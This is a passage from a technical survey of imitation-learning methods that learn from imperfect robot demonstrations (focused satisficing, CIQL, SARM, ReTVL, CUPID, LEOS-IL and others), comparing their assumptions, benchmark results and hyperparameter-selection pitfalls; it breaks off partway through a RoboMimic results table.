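MWAL compares the learner with the demonstrator's average, while *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) compares the learner with each demonstration separately. It draws on Herbert Simon's theory of satisficing, in which people facing a difficult task look for a result they find acceptable rather than the best one. For example, a novice who lands a simulated spacecraft without crashing may be content even if the landing was slow and jerky.

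In their model, each demonstrator has aspiration levels, which are limits on the cost of an attempt or part of one. The levels can differ between people and change as someone improves or tires, and the learner never finds out what they are. But if the learner's attempt has a lower cost than a demonstration on every feature, it is acceptable under any non-negative weights. The learner therefore minimises its subdominance, which measures how far it is from beating a demonstration by a margin:

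$$\text{subdom}(\xi,\tilde\xi)=\sum_k\max\Big(0,\;\alpha_k\big(f_k(\xi)-f_k(\tilde\xi)\big)+1\Big).$$

Here $f_k(\xi)$ is the learner's cost on feature *k*, $f_k(\tilde\xi)$ is the demonstration's cost, and the required margin is $1/\alpha_k$. Suppose a demonstration has costs of 4 for missing the landing pad and 3 for tilting, the learner has costs of 2 and 2.5, and both margins are 1. The first feature contributes nothing because the learner is better by 2, which exceeds the margin. The second contributes 0.5 because the learner is better by only 0.5.

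Reinforcement learning then lowers the average subdominance over all demonstrations. A poor demonstration stops influencing the learner once the learner beats it by the margin on every feature, so nobody has to identify the poor ones beforehand. Another version compares short segments, so a good segment of a poor demonstration can still influence the learner.

For each of five simulated tasks, Shah and colleagues used 100 demonstrations from a partly trained policy. They also recorded non-experts playing the lunar lander game. The table gives true returns averaged over three training runs. T-REX, the ranking method, used the same cost features and sorted the demonstrations into four levels of quality.

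| Task | Demonstrations | GAIL | T-REX, same features | Focused satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 116 | 200 | 199 | 198 |
| Lunar lander | 113 | 256 | 195 | 268 |
| Hopper | 858 | 601 | 2,657 | 1,470 |
| HalfCheetah | 686 | 1,595 | 1,535 | 1,591 |
| Walker2d | 891 | 489 | 90 | 1,688 |
| Lunar lander, human data | 173 | −254 | −310 | 193 |

Focused satisficing was the only one of the three methods to beat the demonstrations' average on every task, and it didn't use rankings. T-REX, which had the rankings, did much better than focused satisficing on Hopper and about equally well on cart-pole and HalfCheetah, but worse on lunar lander with either kind of data and far worse on Walker2d. The result with human data depended on the version, since the one that compares short stretches scored only 6.

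The cost features supply much of the missing information. For the robots, they include the inverse of forward speed and the effort of the motors, which are close to the main terms in the simulators' own rewards. To avoid choosing features by hand, Shah and colleagues also learned them from pairwise preferences between demonstrations, which again requires an oracle. On lunar lander, the policy with learned features beat demonstrations on all the hand-chosen features more than twice as often as another demonstration did. Yet its average return was −269, so the hand-chosen features must have left out something essential to a good landing.

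### Moving straight towards the target

In many robot tasks, the obvious measure of quality is whether the robot is getting closer to its goal. Bu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human Intent from Imperfect Demonstrations with Confidence-based Inverse soft-Q Learning*, turn this into a confidence score for every recorded step. Their method, CIQL, measures the angle θ between the direction in which the robot's gripper moved and the straight line to the target:

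$$w(\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu(\theta/\theta_n-1/2)}}.$$

A movement counts as noise if its angle θ exceeds the noise angle $\theta_n$, and μ is a negative number that makes the score fall from almost 1 to almost 0 as θ approaches $\theta_n$. If the noise angle is 60° and the score at that angle is 0.01, a movement 15° off the line scores 0.91, one at 30° scores 0.5 and one at 45° scores 0.09.

CIQL uses these scores in two ways, which resemble 2IWIL and IC-GAIL. One gives each step the weight *w*/α, which removes noisy steps from training. The other also treats noisy steps as examples of what to avoid and learns a negative reward for them. Both build on IQ-Learn, an imitation method that represents the reward and the policy with a single function and so avoids adversarial training.

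People controlled a simulated arm to grasp an object, and Bu and colleagues sorted the recordings by length into fast, slow and failed attempts. When trained on 30 slow attempts, IQ-Learn succeeded 38% of the time, and the version of CIQL that penalises noise succeeded 72% of the time. With a mixture of 30 fast and slow attempts, the success rates were 28% and 92%. Across all combinations of data, penalising noise raised the success rate by an average of 40 percentage points, and filtering out noise raised it by 30.

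Bu and colleagues' evaluation needs no labelled demonstrations, but someone has to supply the target's position, and the score assumes that a straight approach is best, although they say it needs no prior information. They also tuned the noise angle against the true outcome by comparing success rates, and found that angles between 20° and 60° worked best. They acknowledge that obstacles would be a problem, since a person who moves around a vase would score worse than one who knocks it over. They told demonstrators not to touch the table, but the angle does not capture this rule. During the test, the policy that penalised noise touched the table 8 times, and the one that filtered noise touched it 17 times.

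A straight line is also useful for only part of most tasks. In block stacking, Bu and colleagues applied the score to the approach phase and set the other scores by hand. Successful grasps rose from 33% to 66%, but success at the whole task rose only from 1.5% to 7.5%.

### Progress through stages

Folding a crumpled T-shirt has no single target to approach, and elapsed time is an unreliable measure of progress because some people take much longer than others to flatten the shirt. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that if frames are labeled by elapsed time, with 0.5 marking the halfway point of a recording, the same fully flattened shirt can be labeled anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

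They asked annotators to mark where each stage of the task began and ended. If stage *k* takes up an average share $\bar\alpha_k$ of a demonstration, a frame that is a fraction τ of the way through that stage gets the label

$$y=\sum_{j<k}\bar\alpha_j+\bar\alpha_k\,\tau.$$

Suppose picking up the shirt takes 10% of the time on average, flattening 50% and folding 40%. A frame halfway through folding then has a progress of 0.8, however long that person took to flatten the shirt. SARM is a neural network that learns to predict these labels from video, first predicting the stage and then the progress within it. Its training data include stretches of video played backwards, so that it can recognise lost progress.

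The network then scores unlabelled demonstrations. If φ is the predicted progress, a short stretch of actions from time *t* to *t*+Δ gains $\hat r=\phi_{t+\Delta}-\phi_t$. Reward-aligned behaviour cloning gives the stretch the weight

$$w=\text{clip}\left(\frac{\hat r-(m-2\sigma)}{4\sigma},\,0,\,1\right),$$

where *m* and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the gains, and "clip" limits the result to between 0 and 1. Stretches that lose progress get a weight of zero, and those that gain more than a chosen amount get the full weight.

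Chen and colleagues trained SARM on two sets of T-shirt demonstrations, 200 annotated with detailed stages and 500 with coarser ones, and held back a tenth of each set for testing. They then used SARM to weight 200 hours of demonstrations for a two-armed robot. They tested each policy 12 times from each starting position.

| Training data | From a flat shirt | From a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
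| All demonstrations, equal weights | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Only demonstrations under two minutes | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All, weighted by a model that labels progress by time | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| All, weighted by SARM | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

Keeping only the short demonstrations required no annotation and accounted for most of the gain when the shirt started flat, where the difference between 7 and 10 successes could be chance. SARM's advantage when the shirt started crumpled is too large to be chance. The quality of the progress model also mattered. SARM correctly classified 35 of 36 real attempts as successes, partial successes or failures, while the time-based model correctly classified 27.

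This process relies on judgements of quality in two ways. First, the annotators also marked serious mistakes, such as hitting the table hard, and Chen and colleagues excluded the demonstrations with these mistakes, which is a form of quality labelling. Second, the weights are based on the assumption that faster progress is better. A careful movement that prepares for the next stage but makes little progress may get a lower weight than a rough movement that does the job quickly.

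### Retries as evidence of mistakes

Progress labels based on time or stages rise steadily through a successful demonstration, even while someone grips a block badly and drops it before picking it up again. Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, reject the assumption that progress is steady. They treat a retry as evidence that the moments before it contain a mistake, because people seldom start again unless something has gone wrong.

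Their method, ReTVL, needs an annotator to mark the moment when each correction begins. The annotator doesn't have to decide when the mistake started or when the recovery ended, which people may disagree about. Training then compares three periods around the mark. The value of the situation should be higher well before the mark than close to it, and should rise again afterwards. For each pair of moments, where $V_+$ is the predicted value that should be higher and $V_-$ the one that should be lower, the loss is

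$$-e^{-d/\tau_w}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{V_+-V_-}{T}\right).$$

Here *d* is the time between the mark and the moment that should have the higher value. Comparisons farther from the mark are less certain, so they count for less. The constant $\tau_w$ controls how quickly this weight fades, *T* controls how sharply the loss responds to a difference in value, and σ is the squeezing function from ILEED's formula. This loss is close to T-REX's ranking loss, but it ranks moments within one demonstration instead of whole demonstrations.

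ReTVL drops the assumption of steady progress only near marked retries. Elsewhere, it still labels a successful demonstration's progress by elapsed time, the practice that Chen and colleagues criticise.

Qin and colleagues tested ReTVL on four tasks with a real robot arm. For each task, they annotated 30 demonstrations, trained the model on them, and used it to weight 80 or 200 other demonstrations. Their weighting formula is almost the same as SARM's. They compared ReTVL with RECAP-Value, a model trained on progress alone.

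| Task | Equal weights | Weighted by RECAP-Value | Weighted by ReTVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a spoon | 60% | 65% | 85% |
| Stack blocks | 45% | 80% | 95% |
| Fold a towel | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Open a drawer | 10% | 40% | 60% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so a single row is weak evidence, but over all 80 trials ReTVL succeeded 64 times and RECAP-Value 50 times. The weights also support the explanation, since actions that people had separately marked as bad received an average weight of 0.54 from RECAP-Value and 0.11 from ReTVL. A model can track a task's progress very well and still miss the mistakes. Another model, Robometer, tracked overall progress best, but it rated the situation before a mistake above the one at the retry in only 9% of comparisons, compared with 74% for ReTVL.

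Retries reveal only the mistakes a demonstrator notices. Someone who believes a dangerous shortcut is the right way will never go back and correct it. Some repeated attempts are also not mistakes, as when a robot has to find a hole by touch. Qin and colleagues list exploratory retries and failed corrections among the cases their assumption may not cover.

### Critiques in words

A weight or progress score indicates that an action was poor but not what was wrong with it. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead attaches a short written comment to every state-action pair. Each comment covers the current stage of the task, whether the action was good, and how the movement should change. For a robot inserting a peg, the comment might be that the peg should line up with the hole, that the action was bad because the peg is out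 of line, and that the arm should tilt upwards.

The training has three steps:

1. A program writes a comment for every recorded pair.
2. A small language model learns to predict the comment from the state and the action.
3. The policy learns to copy a trusted set of expert demonstrations, with a penalty when its own action would make the comment on the expert's action less likely.

Writing $\ell(a)$ for how badly the language model predicts the expert's comment when given action *a*, the penalty is

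$$\max\big(0,\;\mathbb E[\ell(a_{\text{policy}})]-\mathbb E[\ell(a_{\text{expert}})]\big).$$

Yang and colleagues prove that a small penalty limits how much return the policy can lose relative to the expert. They assume that two actions get different comments whenever they differ in something that affects the reward. The guarantee does not hold if damage to the equipment affects the reward but the comments never mention it.

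Over eight simulated tasks, cloning the trusted demonstrations succeeded 72% of the time on average. ILID, which also uses the untrusted data, reached 75%, and cloning with critiques reached 79%. Switching to a diffusion policy, which generates actions with a diffusion model, also reached 79% without critiques, so it raised the success rate as much as adding critiques did. Using both gave 83%.

The judgments in these comments come from a program that Yang and colleagues wrote, not from a language model. Its rules for each task use quantities such as the distance to an object and the state of the gripper, so it is in effect an oracle that scores every action. In a further test without a trusted set, they kept only sequences in which the program rated several consecutive actions as good. On a task where a robot sweeps a block sideways, requiring ten such actions instead of two raised the share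 of expert data from 23% to 84%, and the success of plain cloning from 53% to 95%. Adding critiques under the stricter filter gave 88%, so filtering with the program was enough on this task without them.

They also asked o4-mini, an OpenAI model, to write the comments for a task where the robot puts a lid on a box.

| Source of the comments | Success rate of cloning with critiques |
|---|---|
| None (plain cloning) | 54.8% |
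| o4-mini | 55.2% |
| The program's comments, randomly shuffled | 55.6% |
| The program's comments, rewritten at length | 68.0% |
| The program's comments | 80.4% |

In this test, o4-mini's comments were no more useful than random ones. They matched the program's comments on the stage of the task 52% of the time, on the quality of the action 46% and on the movement 19%. Part of the problem was the small size of the language model that learned the comments. With a larger one, a diffusion policy reached 71% when trained on o4-mini's comments and 69% when trained on the program's. Since o4-mini is well behind current models, this test is weak evidence of how useful a pre-trained model's comments would be today.

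### Judging demonstrations by what the policy does

Someone can train a policy and record whether its attempts at the task succeed, instead of describing good behaviour. *Demo-SCORE*, the method introduced in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025), trains a policy on all the demonstrations and runs it at several points during training. It then trains a classifier to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones, and discards demonstrations that look like the failures.

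Agia and colleagues object that such a classifier may blame the wrong thing. If the policy happens to fail more often on a cluttered table, for example, the classifier may reject good demonstrations recorded on cluttered tables. CUPID instead estimates how much each demonstration contributed to the policy's successes and failures. The score of a demonstration ξ is

$$\Psi(\xi)=\mathbb E_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{H}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right],$$

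where τ is a trial run of *H* steps and *R*(τ) is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. The term $\Psi_a$ estimates how much more likely the policy would be to repeat its action *a*′ in state *s*′ if training gave the recorded pair (*s*, *a*) slightly more weight. CUPID computes it from the gradients of the trained policy, so nobody has to retrain the policy without each demonstration in turn.

Suppose half the trials succeed. If giving a demonstration more weight would raise the log-probability of the actions in successful trials by 3 on average and of those in failed trials by 1, its score is proportional to (3 − 1)/2 = 1. If the two increases were swapped, the score would be −1. The sign depends on whether the demonstration made success or failure more likely, regardless of what the demonstration looks like.

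This differs from checking whether the demonstrations themselves succeed, because in Agia and colleagues' setting they all do, and some still harm the policy. The scores can also help choose new demonstrations to add. On the RoboMimic benchmark, training on less than a third of the data could match the best diffusion policies. As with the nut task, though, removing data does not always help.

The success marks are a reward, which recorded behaviour lacks, so they can expose a mistake that every demonstrator shares if it makes the policy fail. But they only distinguish success from failure, so if a dangerous route reliably reaches the goal, CUPID will favour the demonstrations that take it.

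### What these methods save compared with ranking

Ranking demonstrations takes less work than comparing every pair. An efficient sorting procedure needs at most about 1,350 comparisons for 200 demonstrations, and T-REX can learn from a ranked subset of them.

| Method | What people supplied in the tests |
|---|---|
| MWAL | Three features with known signs |
| Focused satisficing | At least three cost features for each task |
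| CIQL | The target's position and a noise angle |
| SARM | Stage boundaries in 700 demonstrations, with serious mistakes marked |
| ReTVL | Retry times and outcomes in 30 demonstrations per task |
| Language critiques | Hand-written rules for each task, usually with a trusted set |
| CUPID | A success or failure mark for each trial run |

Features, angles and rules require no work per demonstration, so they save more labeling as the dataset grows. Instead, the designer has to anticipate everything that matters. For simple tasks, a designer who can do this could come close to writing a reward directly, as MWAL's result without a demonstrator suggests.

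SARM probably saved no labour per video, because its annotators had to watch each one and find several boundaries, which is more work than deciding which of two attempts is better. But they were answering factual questions, such as when folding began, that a careful non-expert can settle, whereas the workers who compared Atari games for T-REX often got the order wrong. Their answers also apply to single moments. Sorting ReTVL's 30 demonstrations would take about 120 comparisons but would not show where in a demonstration the mistake happened.

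CUPID's marks are the easiest to give, but each one requires a trained policy and a setting where the robot's failures are acceptable. Only Shah and colleagues compared their method with one that used rankings of the same demonstrations, and none of these studies measured how much time people spent.

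## How the methods fare when their assumptions fail

Most of the tests so far gave each method data that suited it. RIL-Co had mostly good demonstrations, D-REX cloned a single agent that was clearly better than random, and VILD's main tests added the kind of noise that VILD assumes. A user with unsorted recordings can't ensure that the data suits the method. Two papers compared several methods on the same data, and in both, the data violated some of the methods' assumptions.

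### Rankings made from two checkpoints

In the WGAIL paper, Wang and colleagues ran five other methods on their mixtures of two training checkpoints. Checkpoint 3 is the optimal policy, so a mixture of checkpoints 1 and 3 gives better data than one of 1 and 2. The figures are the distances the robots travelled.

| Robot and checkpoints | GAIL | Behavioural cloning | D-REX | T-REX | 2IWIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
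| Ant, 1 and 2 | 84.5 | 91.5 | 48.6 | 65.1 | 89.0 |
| Ant, 1 and 3 | 113.6 | 135.8 | 63.4 | 9.3 | 130.1 |
| HalfCheetah, 1 and 2 | 102.2 | 99.2 | 28.7 | 95.6 | 101.4 |
| HalfCheetah, 1 and 3 | 85.3 | 118.2 | 84.6 | 32.7 | 85.9 |
| Walker2d, 1 and 2 | 6.7 | 7.6 | 3.1 | −0.1 | 7.6 |
| Walker2d, 1 and 3 | 10.8 | 12.2 | 9.6 | −0.5 | 11.7 |
| Hopper, 1 and 2 | 10.1 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 11.0 |
| Hopper, 1 and 3 | 11.8 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 17.5 |

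D-REX and T-REX did worse than plain GAIL on all eight datasets, although D-REX almost tied with it on the better HalfCheetah data. In the original D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues found the opposite on HalfCheetah, where D-REX scored 973 and GAIL scored 85. Their demonstrations came from one agent rather than two of different quality.

Wang and colleagues suggest that cloning imperfect demonstrations gives D-REX a poor starting policy, which makes it hard to generate a precise ranking. This fits the result on Hopper, where the clone barely moved, so adding noise could hardly make it worse. But on Ant, the policy cloned from the better data travelled farther than GAIL's and more than twice as far as D-REX's. If D-REX's own clone was equally good, the problem arose later, in the fitted reward or in the reinforcement learning that used it.

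Wang and colleagues ranked T-REX's recordings only by checkpoint, so recordings from the same checkpoint were not ranked against each other. T-REX did worse on the better data for all four robots. They attribute this to the coarse ranking, and add that two demonstrators are too few to infer a good reward and that T-REX may sometimes overfit.

Overfitting could explain why better data hurt. A reward function can satisfy a two-level ranking by using any feature that separates the two checkpoints, even one unrelated to distance. Checkpoints that are farther apart differ in more such features. Nobody has tested this explanation. Either way, these results are weak evidence against T-REX with detailed rankings.

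Wang and colleagues also gave 2IWIL inaccurate confidence scores. They used each checkpoint's normalised reward as the score for all its data, but the correct score for a poor checkpoint is usually close to 0. For example, if a poor checkpoint earns 40% of the best reward and supplies half the data, with the best checkpoint supplying the rest, the poor checkpoint's data gets 29% of the total weight (0.4/1.4) when it should get almost none. 2IWIL still beat GAIL on seven of the eight datasets, mostly by small margins.

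### Six demonstrators who share one poor policy

*Imitating the Imperfect*, the November 2026 paper on LEOS-IL, sets a harder test for methods that rely on a majority. Six simulated demonstrators each supplied 5,000 state-action pairs, and all of them mixed the same optimal policy with the same poor one. Their expertise levels ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 in the spread test, where half of all pairs were good, and from 0.05 to 0.15 in the bunched test, where only a tenth were. The table gives average returns over five seeds.

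| | Ant, spread | Ant, bunched | Walker2d, spread | Walker2d, bunched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the demonstrations | 4,016 | 1,816 | 3,097 | 1,063 |
| Poor policy alone | 1,266 | 1,266 | 554 | 554 |
| GAIL | 1,387 | 1,440 | 949 | 738 |
| RIL-Co | 102 | 2 | 1,187 | 1,140 |
| WGAIL | 1,744 | 972 | 665 | 704 |
| ILEED | 1,428 | 1,377 | 440 | 605 |
| LEOS-IL | 6,085 | 5,932 | 3,959 | 2,962 |
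| GAIL, optimal pairs only | 5,660 | 5,542 | 3,703 | 3,533 |

LEOS-IL did about as well as GAIL trained only on the optimal pairs, which no user could pick out. The other methods did far worse.

Plain GAIL's results show that false assumptions about quality only partly explain the methods' poor returns. An ideal imitator would reproduce the mixture of demonstrations and earn their average return, which is 4,016 on Ant in the spread test, but GAIL earned 1,387. One possible cause is that the learner's policy spreads its actions around a single centre in each state, so it can't alternate between two gaits as the mixed demonstrations do. WGAIL and RIL-Co train the same kind of policy and may have the same problem.

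Pan and colleagues attribute RIL-Co's failure to its assumption that most demonstrations are good, and to pseudo-label errors that accumulate during training. The lemma in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* can be used to check how much of the failure the first reason explains. With RIL-Co's usual λ of 0.5, the lemma's coefficient in the spread test is 0.5 − 0.5κ, where κ is the expert share of the learner's behaviour. This stays positive until the learner matches the expert, so in theory the signal should fade but not reverse.

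In the bunched test, the coefficient is 0.1 − 0.5κ, which changes sign at κ = 0.2. On Ant, a learner that stalled at κ = 0.2 would earn about 2,370 (one fifth of the optimal policy's return of 6,766 plus four fifths of the poor policy's 1,266), but RIL-Co earned 2. The lemma also assumes that the learner always behaves like a mixture of the expert and the non-expert, and any such mixture would earn at least as much as the poor policy. RIL-Co's learner was therefore doing something on Ant that neither policy did, so the lemma no longer applied.

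On Walker2d, RIL-Co achieved about twice the poor policy's return and beat GAIL, WGAIL and ILEED in both tests. The share of good data was the same as on Ant, so the lack of a majority of good data can't by itself explain the difference between the two results.

WGAIL needs a nearly optimal discriminator, which Pan and colleagues note that unstable adversarial training may not provide. It also assumes that common actions are good, which is false in the bunched test. Where both policies visit the same state equally often, the poor policy's action is nine times as common as the good policy's, and WGAIL's weights with β = 1 would raise that ratio to 81. On HalfCheetah in this test, WGAIL's return was 3,976, almost the same as the poor policy's 4,030. This was higher than GAIL's 3,163, perhaps because WGAIL copied the poor policy more faithfully. On Ant, WGAIL's return was lower than GAIL's,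 though its results varied widely between seeds.

WGAIL's results can differ widely even with the same share of good data. In WGAIL's own paper, with half the Ant data optimal, the learned policy travelled slightly farther than the optimal policy. In the spread test, with the same share, it earned about a quarter of the optimal policy's return. The two papers measured different things and used different reinforcement-learning algorithms and checkpoints, so it is unclear which change mattered.

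ILEED assumes that errors are random noise around good actions, but here they came from a poor policy whose errors were systematic. Pan and colleagues also blame its reliance on good state descriptions, its assumption that demonstrators cover the states evenly, and its offline training. Offline training probably matters a lot, because behavioural cloning also trains offline and did about as badly. In the spread test on Ant, behavioural cloning scored 1,342 and ILEED 1,428, so estimating expertise made little difference.

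The data fit LEOS-IL's model exactly. No test included two demonstrators with different bad habits, which would violate the model's assumptions. The comparison therefore covers only cases where LEOS-IL's assumptions hold and those of the other methods fail.

### Help from the true reward

LEOS-IL's results also depend on the true proportion of good pairs, which Pan and colleagues used as the selection share *k* but a user wouldn't know. In the spread test on Ant, raising *k* from 0.5 to 0.55 cut the return from 6,085 to 4,110, and raising it to 0.7 cut it to 2,383. Setting *k* too low did much less harm, with the return still at 5,404 when *k* was 0.1.

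The average of LEOS-IL's own expertise estimates is an obvious substitute. It would work in the spread test, where the estimates were almost perfect. But in the bunched test on Ant, the six estimates average 0.197, almost twice the true share. With *k* at 0.2, the return was 1,757, not far above plain GAIL's 1,440. The overestimate was smaller when Pan and colleagues repeated the first stage with other numbers of expert queries. LEOS-IL's precision in those runs implies a share of about 0.13, but even *k* = 0.15 cut the return to 3,663. Low guesses are safer, so a cautious user could halve the estimate, but they would have to know in advance that LEOS-IL tends to overestimate.

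The true reward can also enter when researchers decide which policy to report. Pan and colleagues give two scores for ILEED and behavioural cloning, one for the last five checkpoints of training and one for the checkpoint with the highest true reward. In the spread test they were:

| | ILEED, last five | ILEED, best | Cloning, last five | Cloning, best | LEOS-IL, last five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
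| Ant | 1,428 | 2,189 | 1,342 | 2,089 | 6,085 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,526 | 3,546 | 2,318 | 3,353 | 8,751 |
| Swimmer | 17 | 345 | 21 | 329 | 305 |
| Walker2d | 440 | 1,439 | 308 | 1,473 | 3,959 |

On Swimmer, ILEED reached a policy as good as the optimal one, which scores 340, but then got worse as training continued. Someone who could see the true reward would have stopped at that policy and reported that ILEED beat LEOS-IL. On the other three robots, even ILEED's best checkpoint was far behind. Pan and colleagues used the last five checkpoints for their main comparison, which is fairer because a user can do the same without seeing the true reward.

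The D-REX scores include this kind of help, since each is the best of three runs by true return. If the scores of such runs follow a bell curve, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. For example, if the mean were 1,000 and the standard deviation 400, the reported score would be about 1,340, while a user picking a run at random would average 1,000. Brown and colleagues also used true returns to confirm that noise made their clones worse, which a user with only recordings can't do.

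Tuning on the true reward is common even with expert data. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) used an automated search to try many settings for each algorithm. Each setting was scored by the best of ten evaluations during training, so the true reward determined both the settings and the stopping point.

### Choosing settings without a reward

In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of choosing hyperparameters without the true reward. They trained more than 10,000 agents on nine simulated tasks, using behavioural cloning, a relative of GAIL, and a third method that matches the expert's behaviour without a discriminator. They then simulated users who each tried 25 random settings and picked one policy, some by its true return and others by a substitute measure that doesn't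 need the reward.

When Hussenot and colleagues chose hyperparameters using the true return, all three methods matched the expert on almost every task and sometimes beat it. They regard the wins as an artefact of this selection, since the methods only try to copy the expert. When they used a substitute for the true return, all three methods' returns fell sharply on the four robot-hand tasks. Published scores can therefore greatly overstate what a user would get.

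The best substitute was state divergence, which measures how far the learner's distribution of states is from the demonstrator's. Choosing both the method and the settings by this measure gave an average return close to the expert's. Comparing the learner's actions with the expert's on recorded states worked less well, because it doesn't account for where those actions lead. Using the learner's inferred reward usually worked even worse.

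Settings chosen on one task sometimes worked badly on another. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the demonstrations average 1, the relative of GAIL scored 1.03 on Ant with settings chosen on Ant, but 0.12 with settings chosen on Hopper. Behavioural cloning was less sensitive, scoring 0.91 and 0.77. In the LEOS-IL comparison, Pan and colleagues gave every method's policy the same reinforcement-learning settings on all four robots. Those settings may suit one method much better than another, which could partly explain RIL-Co's collapse on Ant.

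Hussenot and colleagues used only expert demonstrations in their study and left suboptimal ones as an open question. State divergence would be misleading with mixed data because it is lowest when the learner copies the mixture. Suppose going left and going right lead to two different states one unit apart, left is better, and 60% of the demonstrations go left. A learner that also goes left 60% of the time has a divergence of 0, while one that always goes left has a divergence of 0.4, so picking the policy with the lower divergence would mean picking the worse one. Weighting the demonstrations first would help only if the weights were right, and they come from the method that the user is trying to check.

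If a method minimises a single loss, its user can instead keep the run with the lowest loss, as Beliaev and colleagues did for ILEED. They ran GAIL only once, because its training balances the learner against the discriminator and a low loss therefore doesn't identify a good run. Pan and colleagues also chose among ten runs of ILEED by likelihood, but the chosen run had a return of only 17 on Swimmer, so a good fit to the recordings didn't guarantee a good policy.

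Error on held-out demonstrations can also fail to predict success on a real robot. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of policy to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket, then compared their errors on 25 unseen demonstrations with the results of 930 trials. Within each kind, policies with lower error succeeded more often, but only because more training data improved both error and success. Among policies of the same kind trained on the same demonstrations, error didn't predict which would succeed.

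Across different kinds of policy, lower error on held-out demonstrations went with less success. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 trials. This mismatch is partly because Cowling measured the error over different numbers of steps for different policies, but most of the failures occurred because this policy had learned from recordings that began with the arm at rest. In 96% of trials, the arm never moved. Held-out demonstrations can't reveal that failure, because the demonstrator always moves eventually. Removing the idle start from the training recordings raised success from 2 of 40 trials to 34 of 70.

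Cowling's results also show how much choosing policies by their true success can help. Four copies of SmolVLA, a pretrained robot policy, learned from the same 200 demonstrations with different random seeds. They started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten trials, respectively, while their errors differed by about 1%. Once the arm was moving, error predicted success well, with a rank correlation of −0.81 for SmolVLA, so it is still useful for comparing policies that start moving.

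When demonstrations vary in quality, held-out error also favours policies that predict the demonstrators' mistakes, because the held-out recordings contain the same mistakes as the rest. In an extreme case, Shah and colleagues' experiment with learned planners, the method that predicted behaviour best recovered almost none of the reward.

### Failures that a user could notice

Users can detect some failures from the data or the learner's behaviour. State divergence is a poor way to choose between competent policies on mixed data, but it could reveal a learner that behaves like none of the demonstrators, as RIL-Co's did on Ant. D-REX users can check whether the clone visits different states with and without noise. If it doesn't, as may have happened on Hopper, the ranking carries little information. LEOS-IL's variance check detects runs in which the expertise estimates collapse to nearly the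 same value.

In the UID-GAIL paper, Wang and colleagues warn that methods such as WGAIL can fail to produce informative weights when a large share of the demonstrations are poor. This failure would be easy to spot because the weights would be nearly equal. Wang and colleagues also warn that Sasaki and Yamashina's repeated weighting can drift towards a poor majority. That is much harder to notice because training would look normal and the weights would differ clearly, and no statistic of the recordings can reveal that the weights favour the worse demonstrations.

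A person watching the finished policy run would notice if the robot fell over or never started. But that person is judging quality, which reintroduces a small amount of oracle supervision, and they would miss damage that appears only later.

| Family | Assumption | Data that violate it | Observed failure | Can a user detect it without labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority methods | More than half of the pairs are good | A tenth of the pairs are good | RIL-Co earned 2 on Ant, where the poor policy earned 1,266 | Partly. State divergence can expose behaviour unlike any demonstration, but not a faithful copy of a bad majority |
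| Training signals | Common actions are good | One poor policy supplies 90% of the pairs | WGAIL earned 972 on Ant and GAIL 1,440 | Only if the weights become nearly equal |
| Data statistics | Predictable behaviour is good | Sliding a bin is the more predictable technique but has stopped working | DemInf's policy kept sliding the bin | No |
| Added noise | Noise makes the clone worse | The clone hardly moves to begin with | D-REX travelled less than 3 on Hopper and GAIL more than 10 | Partly. A user can see that noise changes nothing, but not that it improves the clone |
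| Error models: ILEED | Errors are random noise around good actions | Errors come from a consistent poor policy | ILEED did about as badly as behavioural cloning on Ant | Partly. Two clusters of actions in one state count against the model, but a mistake that everyone shares does not |
| Error models: LEOS-IL | The demonstrators mix the same two policies, and the user knows the share of good pairs | The user guesses 0.2 when the share is 0.1 | The return on Ant fell from 5,932 to 1,757 | No for a wrong share or an inversion. The variance check catches only a collapse |
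| Trusted sets | The trusted demonstrations cover the task | The learner starts in parts of a maze that the expert never visited | ISW-BC scored 6 out of 100 and ILID 65 | Mostly. A user can measure how far other states are from the trusted ones |
| Task knowledge | The chosen facts include everything that matters | The score omits a rule against touching the table | CIQL's two policies touched the table 8 and 17 times | No. Someone has to notice the missing rule |

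## What real demonstrations look like

How much these failures matter in practice depends on how closely people's mistakes resemble the ones researchers build into their tests. Most tests took imperfect data from half-trained agents, added random noise to a good policy, or mixed an optimal policy with a poor one in fixed proportions. People who operate robots go wrong in other ways. They work slowly, lose their grip and try again, prefer different techniques, and adapt to the limits of their equipment.

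### The same algorithms on machine and human data

RoboMimic, the benchmark behind several earlier results, contains both machine-generated and human demonstrations. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) built it from three sources, described in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. They saved a reinforcement-learning agent at regular points in its training and recorded 300 attempts from each checkpoint. One experienced operator then recorded 200 demonstrations of each task, and a separate group of six operators recorded 50 each. Two of the six were inexperienced ("worse"), two adequate ("okay") and two experienced ("better"). The operators remotely controlled simulated arms, so their demonstrations contain real human mistakes even though the physics is simulated.

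The table gives success rates in per cent at the best checkpoint, averaged over three runs. BC-RNN is behavioural cloning with a memory of earlier steps. BCQ is an offline reinforcement-learning method that also uses a reward for completing the task.

| Task and data | Behavioural cloning | BC-RNN | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube, agent checkpoints | 65 | 71 | 91 |
| Move a can, agent checkpoints | 65 | 69 | 75 |
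| Move a can, one experienced operator | 95 | 100 | 89 |
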